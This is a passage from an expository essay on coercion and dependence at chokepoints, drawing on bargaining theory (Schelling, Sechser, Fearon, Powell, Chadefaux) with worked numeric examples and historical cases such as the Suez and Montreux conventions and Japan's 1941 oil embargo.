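Experiments mostly support the idea that vulnerability can create trust. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) reports the pioneering tests, comparing the hostage theory's predictions with what people did in several experiments. It likens posting a hostage to the custom of drinking wine from the same glass, which gives neither drinker a reason to poison it. A companion article, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats.

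As predicted, people tended to cooperate when every step of the plan, including the last, was in the interest of whoever had to take it, and they tended to choose the course whose worst outcome was least bad (a maximin strategy). The second finding is a reason for caution about relying on expected penalties. A government that judges its options by their worst outcomes may pay little attention to whether the chance of an undeserved cut-off is 10 percent or 30 percent. It may refuse to be in a position where such a cut-off could ruin it.

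A more recent experiment comes closer to Schelling's kidnapper example. In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) randomly paired 186 students in a laboratory at the University of Bologna for a game modeled on a robbery but described as a joint venture. If either player stayed out, each got €4.50. If both joined, one of them, chosen at random, held the proceeds. That player could either share them, which gave each player €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the partner with a €1 loss.

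The students first played eight rounds without knowing that they would be labeled afterward. Those who chose to cheat three times or more were then labeled "hawks" and the rest "doves", which produced 94 hawks and 92 doves. Some students then played rounds in which a hawk's partner could report him after seeing the result. A report cost the hawk €4 and the partner 50 cents. In the last part, hawks could choose whether to reveal their label, and partners could report only the hawks who revealed it.

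Revealing a bad record warns the partner and exposes the hawk to a fine, so it makes sense only as a hostage that the partner can use to punish cheating. Cheating brought in an extra €2 and a report cost €4, so by the deterrence condition a hawk should share if cheating raised the chance of a report by more than 50 percentage points. When two hawks had exposed themselves, each could also choose to report the other only if the other reported first. If both chose this option, neither paid a fine. Gambetta and Przepiorka found that students understood the advantage of revealing compromising information and used it to cooperate.

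This is a little surprising if players are purely selfish, because a selfish player wouldn't pay 50 cents to punish a stranger once the money was gone. The threat of a report should have been empty unless people expected others to punish out of anger or principle. A controller that would lose by closing a chokepoint has the same problem making its threat credible.

How people become vulnerable also matters. In *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability*, Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017) let players choose how severely the other player could punish them. In one version, players made a single unconditional choice, and in another they could raise their vulnerability in small steps that depended on the other player's choices. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options. Those who wanted to cooperate made themselves more vulnerable, and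 cooperated more, when they could do it in steps. Two countries that gradually open their markets to each other are in a similar position, because either can stop as soon as the other does.

These experiments are better evidence about dependence that a country chooses, for example by joining a common market, than about dependence imposed by geography. The players chose whether to expose themselves, knew the size of every penalty and could count on the computer to impose it. A country whose only route to the sea runs through another country's strait has no such choice, so its neighbours can't read its dependence as a sign of goodwill. The players also had no army that could take the hostage back.

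### Why strong controllers ask for too much

So far the controller has only wanted the city to leave an island alone. Controllers also use their position to force others to act, and must then decide how much to demand. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser argues that strength makes this decision riskier. A coercer doesn't know exactly how much its target would give up to avoid a fight. A larger demand brings more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail, and a strong coercer will ask for more because it has little to fear from failure.

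Sechser's model concerns war, but its reasoning also applies to a strait. Suppose the controller knows only that the city would lose between 20 and 100 from a closure, with every value equally likely. The city agrees to any demand smaller than its loss and refuses anything larger, and after a refusal the controller closes the strait. If the controller would lose nothing from a closure, its best demand is 50, and the city refuses 37.5 percent of the time. If the controller would lose 40, its best demand is 30, and the city refuses 12.5 percent of the time.

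The stronger controller's threats fail three times as often, but it gets more on average. A high failure rate can therefore be a sign of strength, and measuring power by the share of threats that succeed would put the two controllers in the wrong order. More failed threats also mean more closures, which are bad for anyone else who uses the strait. Similarly, Sechser expects threats to succeed more often when the coercer thinks the target is determined to resist, because the coercer then asks for less.

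Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's attempt to coerce Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, a new border and several islands to protect Leningrad from a German attack. The Finns made counteroffers but refused the main demands, and the Soviet Union invaded at the end of November. Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Sechser thinks Stalin might have asked for less if he had foreseen the losses.

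His earlier article, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), offers a different explanation for the failures of powerful states. A target may be able to live with the present demand but fear that giving in will bring another. A strong coercer struggles to calm this fear because it could easily make more demands.

In the port city's case, suppose the controller demands something worth 20 and the expected penalty for refusing is 42. The city should agree if this is the only demand. If it expects two more of the same size, it would lose 60 by agreeing to all three, which is more than the penalty. But the later demands are a reason to refuse now only if the first concession makes the city weaker, or makes it look weak. Otherwise, it could give in today and refuse tomorrow on the same terms.

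Finland's position fits this requirement, because the islands and border land that Stalin wanted would have helped defend the country against him. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and by the following August the Soviet Union had annexed all three. The Finns couldn't have known this when they refused, but the annexations suggest their fear was reasonable. Still, the Finnish case doesn't settle which explanation is better. The Finns kept refusing after Stalin moderated some of his demands, which suggests distrust, but he moved so little that the demands may simply have been too large.

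In other cases, strong coercers do sometimes succeed. The United States was far stronger than France in 1945 and Britain in 1956, and each gave way when Washington threatened to withhold something it needed. Both times, Washington demanded only that troops leave a particular place, and neither government had much reason to think it would next demand French or British home territory. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles and publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and the Soviets withdrew them.

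In 2003, by contrast, George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam refused, since complying would have meant losing everything he might have hoped to save by it. The size of the demand explains well enough why the threat failed, whether or not he also feared a second demand. Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait in 1990 and 1991 is harder to explain this way, because that demand was limited and the American-led army was overwhelming.

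These few cases are not enough to establish how often either explanation holds, but they are evidence against the simple claim that great strength makes coercion fail. Strength seems to undermine coercion by leading to large demands and to doubt about what will come next, and the party that controls the chokepoint can reduce both.

### Why a controller might limit itself

A controller that wants others to depend on it has a reason to make their dependence safe. Clayton and colleagues show this in a model where each country first decides how far to rely on the dominant power's financial services and how far to build its own. The dominant power then makes its demands. Each country that leaves the dominant power's services makes them less useful to those that stay.

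The countries anticipate the dominant power's demands. In the simplest version of the model, each protects itself by cutting its ties completely, which leaves the dominant power with nobody to coerce. Every country ends up worse off than if there had been neither coercion nor any defence against it. If the dominant power can commit beforehand to ask for less, the others restore their ties, and both its power and their welfare increase.

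To illustrate, suppose the port city must choose, before it knows the toll, between relying on the strait and investing in a land route that would be worth 60 a year after costs. If it chooses the strait, its trade is worth 100, but its only fallback is the old road, worth 40. A controller that can set any toll will then charge almost 60, leaving the city with about 40. The city foresees this and builds the land route, so the controller gets nothing. If the controller can commit to a toll of at most 30, the city chooses the strait because it keeps at least 70, and any cap below 40 would have the same effect.

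Clayton and colleagues interpret the rules and institutions that the leading power set up after 1945 as a form of economic statecraft, while economists more often see such institutions as serving the common good. In their model, a dominant power may value rules that bind only itself, because other countries will then take fewer precautions against it.

Once the city has decided not to build the land route, the controller's interests change, and it would like to raise the toll from 30 to nearly 60. A promise not to do so is useful only if something prevents the controller from breaking it, and the model does not cover how a government can arrange that.

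Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers how people bind themselves in order to drive a harder bargain. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't convince the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

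Schelling saw that the plan could fail because the seller could find the third party and pay him a little to cancel the bet. If the buyer had bet with many people, buying them all off might be too expensive. A controller that wants to promise restraint could use the same device, and a treaty with many signatories is about as close as governments come to it.

### Two treaties on open passage

The best-known attempts to make a chokepoint safe to depend on are the Constantinople Convention of 1888, on the Suez Canal, and the Montreux Convention of 1936, on the Turkish Straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea.

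Nine powers signed the Constantinople Convention, among them Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the Ottoman Empire, to which Egypt formally belonged. They agreed to keep the Suez Canal open to merchant ships and warships of every country, in war as well as peace, and never to blockade it. They also banned fighting in the canal and its ports. The Ottoman and Egyptian rulers could still act to defend Egypt.

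Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882 and at first accepted the convention only so far as it did not interfere with the occupation. Britain kept the promise in 1935 by letting Italian troops through the canal, even though they were on their way to attack Ethiopia. But it blocked its enemies' ships during both world wars. After the 1948 war, Egypt barred Israeli ships. The United Nations Security Council told Egypt in 1951 to lift the restrictions, but Israeli ships did not use the canal freely until the two countries made peace in 1979.

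In April 1957, soon after the war over the canal, Egypt declared that it would respect the convention. It also promised not to raise tolls by more than 1 percent in any year without negotiation, and to accept arbitration if the talks failed. This limit on tolls is very close to the cap in the port city example. Egypt had just taken over the canal company and needed shipowners to keep using the canal.

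Under the Montreux Convention, merchant ships of every country may pass freely through the Turkish Straits in peacetime and in a war in which Turkey is neutral. Countries without a Black Sea coast may send only a limited tonnage of warships into that sea, for no more than 21 days. If Turkey is neutral in a war, it must keep out the warships of both sides, except those returning to their home bases. If Turkey is at war or believes that war is imminent, it may decide which warships pass.

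This convention has lasted better, though not perfectly. During the Second World War, some German naval vessels passed through as merchant ships, and the Allies protested. In 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a share in the defence of the straits, and Turkey refused. Since 1956 any party could have ended the treaty on two years' notice, but none has. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Turkey closed the straits to both countries' warships under the rules and let merchant ships continue. The convention caps Turkey's charges in gold francs, but Turkey chooses the exchange rate, and by changing it that year it raised the charges about fivefold.

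The two records suggest that a promise of open passage is easier to believe if keeping it would not endanger the controller. The Suez rules required whoever ran the canal to let enemy warships through in wartime, and controllers fighting for survival did not comply. The Montreux rules let Turkey protect itself, and they also benefit Russia by limiting the foreign warships near its coast. But the two cases differ in many other ways, including that Egypt was a battlefield in the Second World War while Turkey stayed out of most of it.

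Complete openness also weakens deterrence. Both treaties reduce q0, the risk of a closure for a party that behaves, which makes dependence safer. But a controller that has given up the right to close the passage has reduced q1 as well. If both are zero, the city has no reason to fear a closure, even if it takes the island. To deter the city, the controller has to keep the power to close the strait in response to particular acts, and convince the city that it will not close it for anything else.

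## When does it make sense for the dependent party to strike first?

The port city left the disputed island alone because it would probably lose the strait if it attacked. That reasoning depends on the city being in much the same position next year. If its position is getting worse, it may do better by fighting now than by accepting the peace it can expect later. But war harms both sides, so it is not obvious why they wouldn't make a deal instead.

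### Why two sides that can bargain would ever fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with $100 that two people can keep if they agree how to split it. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. These splits span a range of $40, the combined cost of the war.

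Unequal strength shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If one person had an 80 percent chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to that person and nothing to the other. The stronger person would then demand at least $60, and the weaker one would still do better by accepting than by fighting.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach any deal in the range. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. For example, a controller that doesn't know how much a closure would hurt the city may demand too much. The city can't solve this by announcing its true loss, because the controller has reason to doubt it. A city that would lose 100 could get better terms by claiming it would lose only 20. Misjudging the other side's strength can also prevent a deal. In the $100 example, if each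 person is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both.

The other reason is that one side may not keep the deal, which is known as the commitment problem. Fearon gives less weight to the idea that some prizes cannot be divided, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for agreement. Two states could toss a coin for a strait and avoid a war, but the loser would have little reason to honour the result.

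Powell also thinks scholars have relied too much on hidden information to explain war. Some wars go on long after each side has learned what the other can do, and some begin because a government has found out what its opponent wants. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims when he annexed Austria in 1938. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. Better information made war more likely, which is hard to explain if ignorance was the main obstacle to a deal.

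### A deal that won't last

Suppose the city and the controller dispute a fishing ground worth 1 a year. The controller has stopped the city's fuel, and the city's navy will be weaker once its tanks run low. The city has a chance p of winning a war now and a smaller chance p′ if it waits a year. A war costs the city c, and the winner keeps the fishing ground for good. The discount factor d is the value today of 1 received a year from now, so permanent possession is worth 1/(1 − d). The city attacks if

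p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × (p′/(1 − d) − c)

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the most the city can expect from waiting. This year the controller can give the city the whole fishing ground, worth 1. From next year the controller will offer only enough to stop the city from fighting, and that amount depends on the city's weaker navy.

Suppose the city's chance of winning is p = 0.6 now and p′ next year, the discount factor is d = 0.9, and the loss from fighting is c = 1. Permanent possession is then worth 10, and fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the controller offers everything it can this year, waiting is worth 0.1 + 9p′, so the city attacks if p′ is below about 0.54. If its chance will fall from 60 to 58 percent, the city waits, because waiting is still worth 5.3. If its chance will fall to 50 percent, waiting is worth only 4.6, and the city attacks despite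 this offer.

Both sides would do better than war if the city received 55 percent of the catch every year. The deal would be worth 5.5 to the city, which expects 5 from war. It would be worth 4.5 to the controller, which would get 3 from war if the fighting did equal damage to both sides. But next year, with the weaker navy, war would be worth only 4 to the city, the same as receiving 40 percent of the catch each year. The controller could then cut the city's share to 40 percent, and the city would accept. The city can foresee this, so it would not believe a promise of 55 percent today.

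A higher cost of war does little to deter the city. If c rises from 1 to 3, the city still attacks when p′ is below about 0.52. The higher cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also makes waiting less attractive, because the city will accept less next year to avoid a war.

Patience makes an attack more likely because a patient city gives more weight to the years when it will have to accept a smaller share. With d at 0.8, the city attacks only if p′ is below 0.45, but with d at 0.95 the threshold rises to about 0.58. By contrast, in many other bargaining problems, people who care about the future cooperate more because they don't want to spoil it.

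The formula is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rearranged. He stresses that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. It has this fear partly because it can't commit itself now to rejecting that peace later. If the city could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept 40 percent, the controller would gain nothing from the city's empty tanks, and the city would have no reason to fight now.

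One of Fearon's examples is the American-led war against Iraq after it occupied Kuwait in 1990. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States. Fearon argues that the war aimed to stop Iraq from dominating the sale of oil, because American reliance on oil would have given Iraq considerable bargaining power. He cites a history by Dilip Hiro, according to which Iraq's possible economic leverage was the president's main concern at the first National Security Council meeting after the invasion of Kuwait. If Fearon is right, a dependent party fought to prevent a chokepoint from forming. But the evidence is thin, because the president's concern at one early meeting doesn't show how much it mattered compared with the other reasons for war.

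Fearon also applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would act more aggressively in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but could not have bound itself to keep the promise. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to governments racing to build superhuman AI.

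Powell describes a further reason to fight that applies even if neither side is getting weaker. Suppose the city must spend 8 a year on guard ships for as long as a hostile controller holds the strait. With d at 0.9, the present value of that spending is 80. A war would cost 30 and have a 60 percent chance of ending the threat for good. If the city lost, it would still have to pay for the ships, so the expected cost of war is 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 62, which is less than the cost of standing guard. If the ships cost less than 5 a year, standing guard would be cheaper than war, so protection can keep the peace if it is cheap enough to maintain.

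### Small concessions that change the balance

In the fishing dispute, the city's navy grew weaker regardless of what the two sides agreed about the catch. Often, though, a concession itself shifts the balance, because what one side gives up would help the other in a war. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models this problem as two states dividing territory. Each year, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The division they agree on this year determines their chances in a war next year.

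Fearon shows that if a state's strength changes smoothly with the territory it holds, the weaker state doesn't fight at once, even though every concession leads to another. Each year, the stronger state takes a slice of territory too small to be worth a war.

Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the two states start with half each, war lowers the defender's payoff by 1, and d is 0.9. The other state then takes 1 percent of the territory each year. The defender gives way each time and disappears after fifty years without a war. If territory had no effect on strength, the defender would give up 10 percent in the first year and nothing after that. The defender resists much harder when its land is also a source of strength, but only enough to slow its disappearance.

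A state that keeps conceding small pieces of territory may still survive. When a little extra territory greatly improves a state's chances in war, the state that starts ahead tends to take all of the other's territory. When extra territory matters less, the concessions get smaller and the two states settle near an equal division.

War can break out if a small concession would sharply increase the recipient's power. Fearon gives the example of two states divided by a river, where an army that gains a foothold on the far bank can conquer everything beyond it. He also mentions the Golan Heights. The state that wants the land might prefer to take it and stop there, but it can't commit to stopping.

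A chokepoint can create such a jump. Suppose the city shares a coast worth 1 a year equally with a rival. The rival has the better army and would have a 65 percent chance of winning a war. It wants a small headland that is valuable only because guns there could close the strait. Holding the headland would raise that chance to 90 percent. With the same costs and discount factor as before, fighting now is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 to the city. If the city gives up the headland, it gets 0.5 this year. After that, the rival can leave it with almost nothing, because a 10 percent chance of winning is worth no more than the war would cost. The city therefore fights, because it expects to get more from war now than from giving up the headland.

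If the headland raised the rival's chance only from 65 to 67 percent, conceding it would be worth about 2.6 to the city, so the city would let the rival have it.

Fearon adds that a jump leads to war only if one side is already dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than accept the present division permanently. The rival is dissatisfied because war is worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 to it, while half the coast is worth 5. If its chance of winning were only 55 percent, war would be worth 4.5. The city would still refuse to hand over the headland, but the rival would accept the refusal rather than fight.

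This condition explains why many straits stay peaceful even though controlling them would bring a great advantage. If no party is prepared to fight for a headland, its holder doesn't need to give it up. The danger comes when a party has grown strong enough to want more than it has and the chokepoint is the next thing it could take. The same problem can arise when a dissatisfied dependent party demands a share in running the strait, because agreeing would require the controller to give up much of its power at once.

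Not every chokepoint creates a sudden shift in power. A government can hand out export licences a few at a time, and a buyer can add a second supplier gradually. A narrow strait is harder to share in stages if a battery on one shore can stop every ship. Authority over a hub can also change suddenly. If a parliament passes a law that lets the government order a payment network to exclude a country, the balance changes on the day the law takes effect, even though the network is the same as before.

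### When the controller is running out of time

The controller can also be the party whose position is getting worse. Suppose the strait has been free to use, and the city is building an equally good land route that will open in two years. A closure now would cost the city 60 this year and 60 next year, which is worth 114 today with d at 0.9, so the controller can demand a concession worth up to 114. A year from now it can demand at most 60, and after the route opens it can demand nothing.

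A controller that wants something permanent, such as a change to the border, should therefore ask before the route opens. If the city refuses, the controller also has less to lose by carrying out its threat, because it will lose the city's business anyway.

The controller's promises become harder to believe for the same reason. A controller that has capped its toll at 30 could gain nearly 30 more by breaking the cap for a year. If that makes a city that would have stayed for good leave after the year, the controller loses future tolls with a present value of 270, so it keeps its promise. If the city's own route opens next year anyway, the controller has no later tolls to lose. The city should therefore raise its estimate of q0, the chance of a closure even if the city behaves, as the opening date approaches.

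Building a way around a chokepoint can therefore be most dangerous just before it is finished. The controller has the strongest reason to use its leverage then, provided it believes the city will finish the bypass. If the project might still run out of money, closing the chokepoint could persuade the city to pay whatever it takes, and the controller would bring about the loss it feared.

The condition for a preventive attack also applies to the controller. If it would win a war 60 percent of the time today but only 50 percent of the time once the city has its own route, it has the same reason to attack as the city with the emptying fuel tanks. The city could try to reassure the controller by promising to keep sending half its goods through the strait for twenty years, but once the new route is open, the controller will have no way to enforce the promise.

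### Bargaining over the source of power

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that the usual theory lets states bargain over everything except the shift in power that causes the conflict. If one state's growing strength frightens another, it can give up some of that strength. In his two-period model, the states divide both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. He proves that they always avoid war if they can bargain over both, however large or fast the coming shift in power would have been.

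In the fishing dispute, the controller would only have to keep the city's chance of winning above about 54 percent, rather than restore it to 60 percent. It could perhaps do this by releasing enough fuel for most of the fleet. A promise to send the fuel next year would fail for the same reason as the promise of 55 percent of the catch, which is that the controller could break it. But the controller can't easily take back fuel that is already in the city's tanks. This kind of bargain works because it changes what the two sides will be able to do, so neither has to trust the other's intentions.

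Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, destroying finished and half-built ships to meet the limits. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel, which any large war would have required, under a common authority. This example is the closest to a shared chokepoint. The authority couldn't physically enforce its rules, but it could see which members were breaking them and warn the others early.

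These bargains fail if the parties cannot transfer the source of power. Chadefaux gives experience, training, morale and knowledge as examples, but thinks the problem is smaller than it seems, because these qualities win wars only in combination with weapons and other material things that a state can give up. Bargains also fail when the source of power cannot be divided, as with a state's first nuclear weapon. The controller of the headland may likewise have to choose between a concession that changes nothing and one that leaves it exposed.

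Concessions are harder when a state's power comes from something it also values for its own sake, such as economic growth. A state can scrap warships without making its people poorer, but slowing its growth would hurt them. Chadefaux doubts that China would grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbours. He also shows that Fearon's result, in which gradual concessions keep the peace, depends on both sides caring equally about the future. A declining state that cares a lot about the future will ask for a large concession now to protect its future strength, and a rising state that cares mostly about the present won't concede that much.

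A threat from another country can also discourage the controller from reassuring the city. Removing its guns from the headland would leave it weaker against a neighbour on its other border. If it might lose more to that neighbour than it would save by avoiding war with the city, it may prefer to fight the city.

Leaders must also win support at home for such bargains. Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi agreed to a naval treaty in London in 1930. Many right-wing politicians and much of the army regarded it as treason, and an assassin shot him that year. Even if the leader survives, a successor can abandon the agreement. On 30 July 1914, French prime minister René Viviani ordered troops back ten kilometres from the German border to reduce the risk of a clash. General Joffre later reversed the order.

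Chadefaux suspects that bargains over power are more common than recorded cases suggest, because states often hold back without negotiating. A government may never start building a fleet that it knows would alarm its neighbour. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, since a decision not to build looks the same as a lack of interest in building. His examples show that states can bargain over power, but not how often such a bargain prevented a war.

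### Fear of being struck first

A pre-emptive attacker fears what the other side may do soon, not a slow decline. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

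The $100 example shows how large the advantage of striking first must be to make a peaceful split unstable. Suppose the side that attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 60 − 20 = $40, and both sides would still accept any split that gives each at least $40. If the first attacker wins 75 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to each side, and satisfying both would take $110 when there is only $100. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but each would have a reason to break the agreement by attacking first.

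Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another case of a rapid shift in power. If a state decides not to attack, its opponent gets the chance to strike first, and the state's own prospects immediately become much worse. The same reasoning covers preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategic places.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause war by itself. Even in July 1914, European leaders, who held extreme views about the value of attacking first, worried about it only late in the crisis, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks the advantage mostly shrinks the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. Chadefaux cites the political scientist Dan Reiter's finding that pre-emptive wars almost never happen, but says this may be because states withdraw troops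 and weapons before the temptation to attack becomes too great.

A milder problem arises when neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. Schelling thought fear could grow in this situation as each side worried about the other's fear. Powell later argued that this can't happen between rational opponents, and Fearon thinks two governments would probably manage to talk their way out of it. But a tense government may be hard to reassure, because an opponent planning a surprise attack would also say it wanted peace.

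A tough controller can calm or frighten the city, depending on what the city would lose by waiting. Suppose an attack on a peaceful controller would cost the city 10, a war that both sides started would cost it 30, and a surprise attack by the controller would cost it 50. If r is the chance that the controller is about to attack, striking first costs the city 10 + 20r on average and waiting costs it 50r, so the city attacks when r is above 1/3. A controller that seems more aggressive therefore makes the city more likely to attack, even though the city has nothing to gain from war.

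More weapons can make a first strike more likely. If the controller buys missiles that double the damage the city suffers in both kinds of war, the city attacks once r is above 20 percent, because the missiles add more to the damage of being caught unprepared than to the damage of attacking first. Forts have the opposite effect if they only increase the city's losses in an unprovoked attack. If the city would lose 25 instead of 10 in such an attack, it waits until r is above 56 percent.

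Toughness works better when greed is the main danger. Suppose the two sides are competing for the island. The city gains 10 if it moves in and the controller does nothing, but loses 60 if both move in and fight. If the city stays out and the controller takes the island, the city loses 20. The city now moves only if the chance that the controller will move is below 20 percent. A controller that raises this chance from 10 to 30 percent deters the city, because losing the island hurts the city much less than fighting over it.

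A city that could survive a closure for a year has time to find out what the controller intends, while one with only a month of fuel left may have to decide whether to strike before it knows. The controller can make the city less fearful by letting it fill its tanks, but then the controller can't demand as much by threatening to close the strait.

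## When has a closed chokepoint led to war?

In the summer of 1941, Japan's leaders knew roughly how many months of oil they had left, and they argued until December about what to do before it ran out.

### Japan, 1941

Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, according to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009). The only other convenient producer that could meet Japan's needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the war increased its need for American oil.

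The United States closed this chokepoint in stages. In July 1940 it stopped selling Japan aviation fuel and some kinds of scrap metal. Over the following months it added all scrap iron, then steel, copper and other materials, but it still allowed most oil sales. Japan did not attack the United States during this year of partial closure. In July 1941, Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, from which they could reach British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States, so Japanese buyers needed one permit to export American goods and another to spend their own dollars on them.

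Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing. He had told his senior diplomats in October 1940 that a complete cut-off would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. But officials in the State and Treasury departments who wanted a harder line refused every application. Roosevelt discovered this after returning from a meeting with Churchill in August 1941, and he let the refusals stand. Record suggests that he may have feared looking weak, or may have decided that war was coming anyway. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy that began soon after the First World War. If Record is right, the United States closed the chokepoint more tightly than Roosevelt had intended.

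Record puts Japan's fuel stocks at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and less if it fought a large campaign. The reference publisher EBSCO gives three years in peacetime and half that in war. In September the head of Japan's planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, told the Emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use.

The United States would restore trade if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from both Indochina and China. About 180,000 Japanese soldiers had already died in China. Japan's leaders also feared that Washington would next demand Manchuria, and perhaps Korea and Taiwan. Both of Sechser's explanations for refusal fit, because the demand was enormous and another might follow. Giving in would also have left Japan still buying its oil from the United States. In November, Japan offered to leave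 southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil again and stopped obstructing its aims in China. Washington refused and repeated its demand for a full withdrawal.

Senior ministers and officers in Tokyo met 56 times between April and December 1941 to discuss whether to go to war. Few of them expected to win a long war. Admiral Yamamoto, the fleet commander, had warned that he could promise six months or a year of success and nothing after that. Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so should fight. Japan's navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected that to fall to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. They thought the odds were bad and would get worse if Japan waited, which is almost exactly the condition for a preventive attack.

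The way these men shared responsibility also made it harder to reject war. The army considered war with the United States the navy's business and saw no reason to object unless the navy said it could not win. The navy's leaders would not say that outright. Their best hope was that the Americans would tire of fighting from island to island and agree to a settlement.

None of this fully explains Pearl Harbor, since the oil Japan wanted was Dutch. Japan's naval leaders insisted that the United States would fight if Japan attacked Britain's colonies, and they worried about American forces in the Philippines, beside Japan's route south. Record notes that they seem to have overlooked how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war over another country's colonies. The embargo gave Japan a reason to seize the oilfields, but its attack on the United States also depended on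 the belief that the Americans would fight if it moved south.

### The embargo or the empire?

The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a general explanation for cases like this one in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. Copeland argues that dependence can keep the peace, as liberals think, or cause war, as realists think, depending on the trade a state expects in the future. A state that expects trade to continue has a lot to lose by fighting, but peace offers it much less if it expects to be cut off, even if the goods are still arriving.

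An open strait is worth 60 a year more to the port city than a closed one, so permanent access is worth 600 with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a war would cost the city 100 and give it an even chance of seizing the strait for good, with the strait closed to it if it lost. War is then worth 0.5 × 600 − 100 = 200. Even if traffic this year is the same, the city's choice depends on how likely it thinks the strait is to stay open permanently. If it thinks the chance is 90 percent, peace is worth 540 and it has no reason to attack. If it thinks the chance is only 10 percent, peace is worth 60 and it attacks.

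Suppose the city is less dependent, so that an open strait is worth only 10 a year more than a closed one. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 100 = −50, so the city stays at peace whatever it expects about future access. But with a 90 percent chance of continued access, peace beats war by only 140, compared with 340 for the more dependent city. In this example, greater dependence gives the city more reason to stay at peace when it expects to keep access, but makes war attractive when it expects to lose it.

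Copeland also describes a trade-security spiral. A state that doubts its supplier tries to become less dependent, perhaps by expanding abroad. The supplier sees this as a threat and restricts trade, which confirms the doubts. Copeland studied 40 periods of crisis and war among the great powers between 1790 and 1991, and counts 86.7 percent of the relevant ones as support for his theory. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer in the roundtable, objects that the book dismisses some of these cases in a few sentences and has no clear rule for where one case ends and the next begins. The percentage is therefore less exact than it looks.

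A rival explanation attributes the Pacific War mainly to Japan's expansion. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, invaded China in 1937, and in 1940 claimed South-East Asia as part of its sphere. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, an Imperial Conference approved the move into southern Indochina, which greatly increased the risk of war with the United States. Congress had voted in 1940 to expand the American navy by 70 percent, so Japan's relative strength at sea would have declined even if the oil had kept coming. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941.

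Japan's expansion explains why the two countries were in conflict and why the United States imposed the embargo, but it explains the timing of the war less well. If American oil had kept arriving, Japan could have occupied Indochina and waited to see whether Germany defeated Britain or the Soviet Union. Under the embargo, waiting would weaken Japan. Japan's leaders had been divided over whether they could move south without fighting the United States, and the historian Akira Iriye, whom Record quotes, thinks the embargo ended this ambiguity by making them choose between retreat and war.

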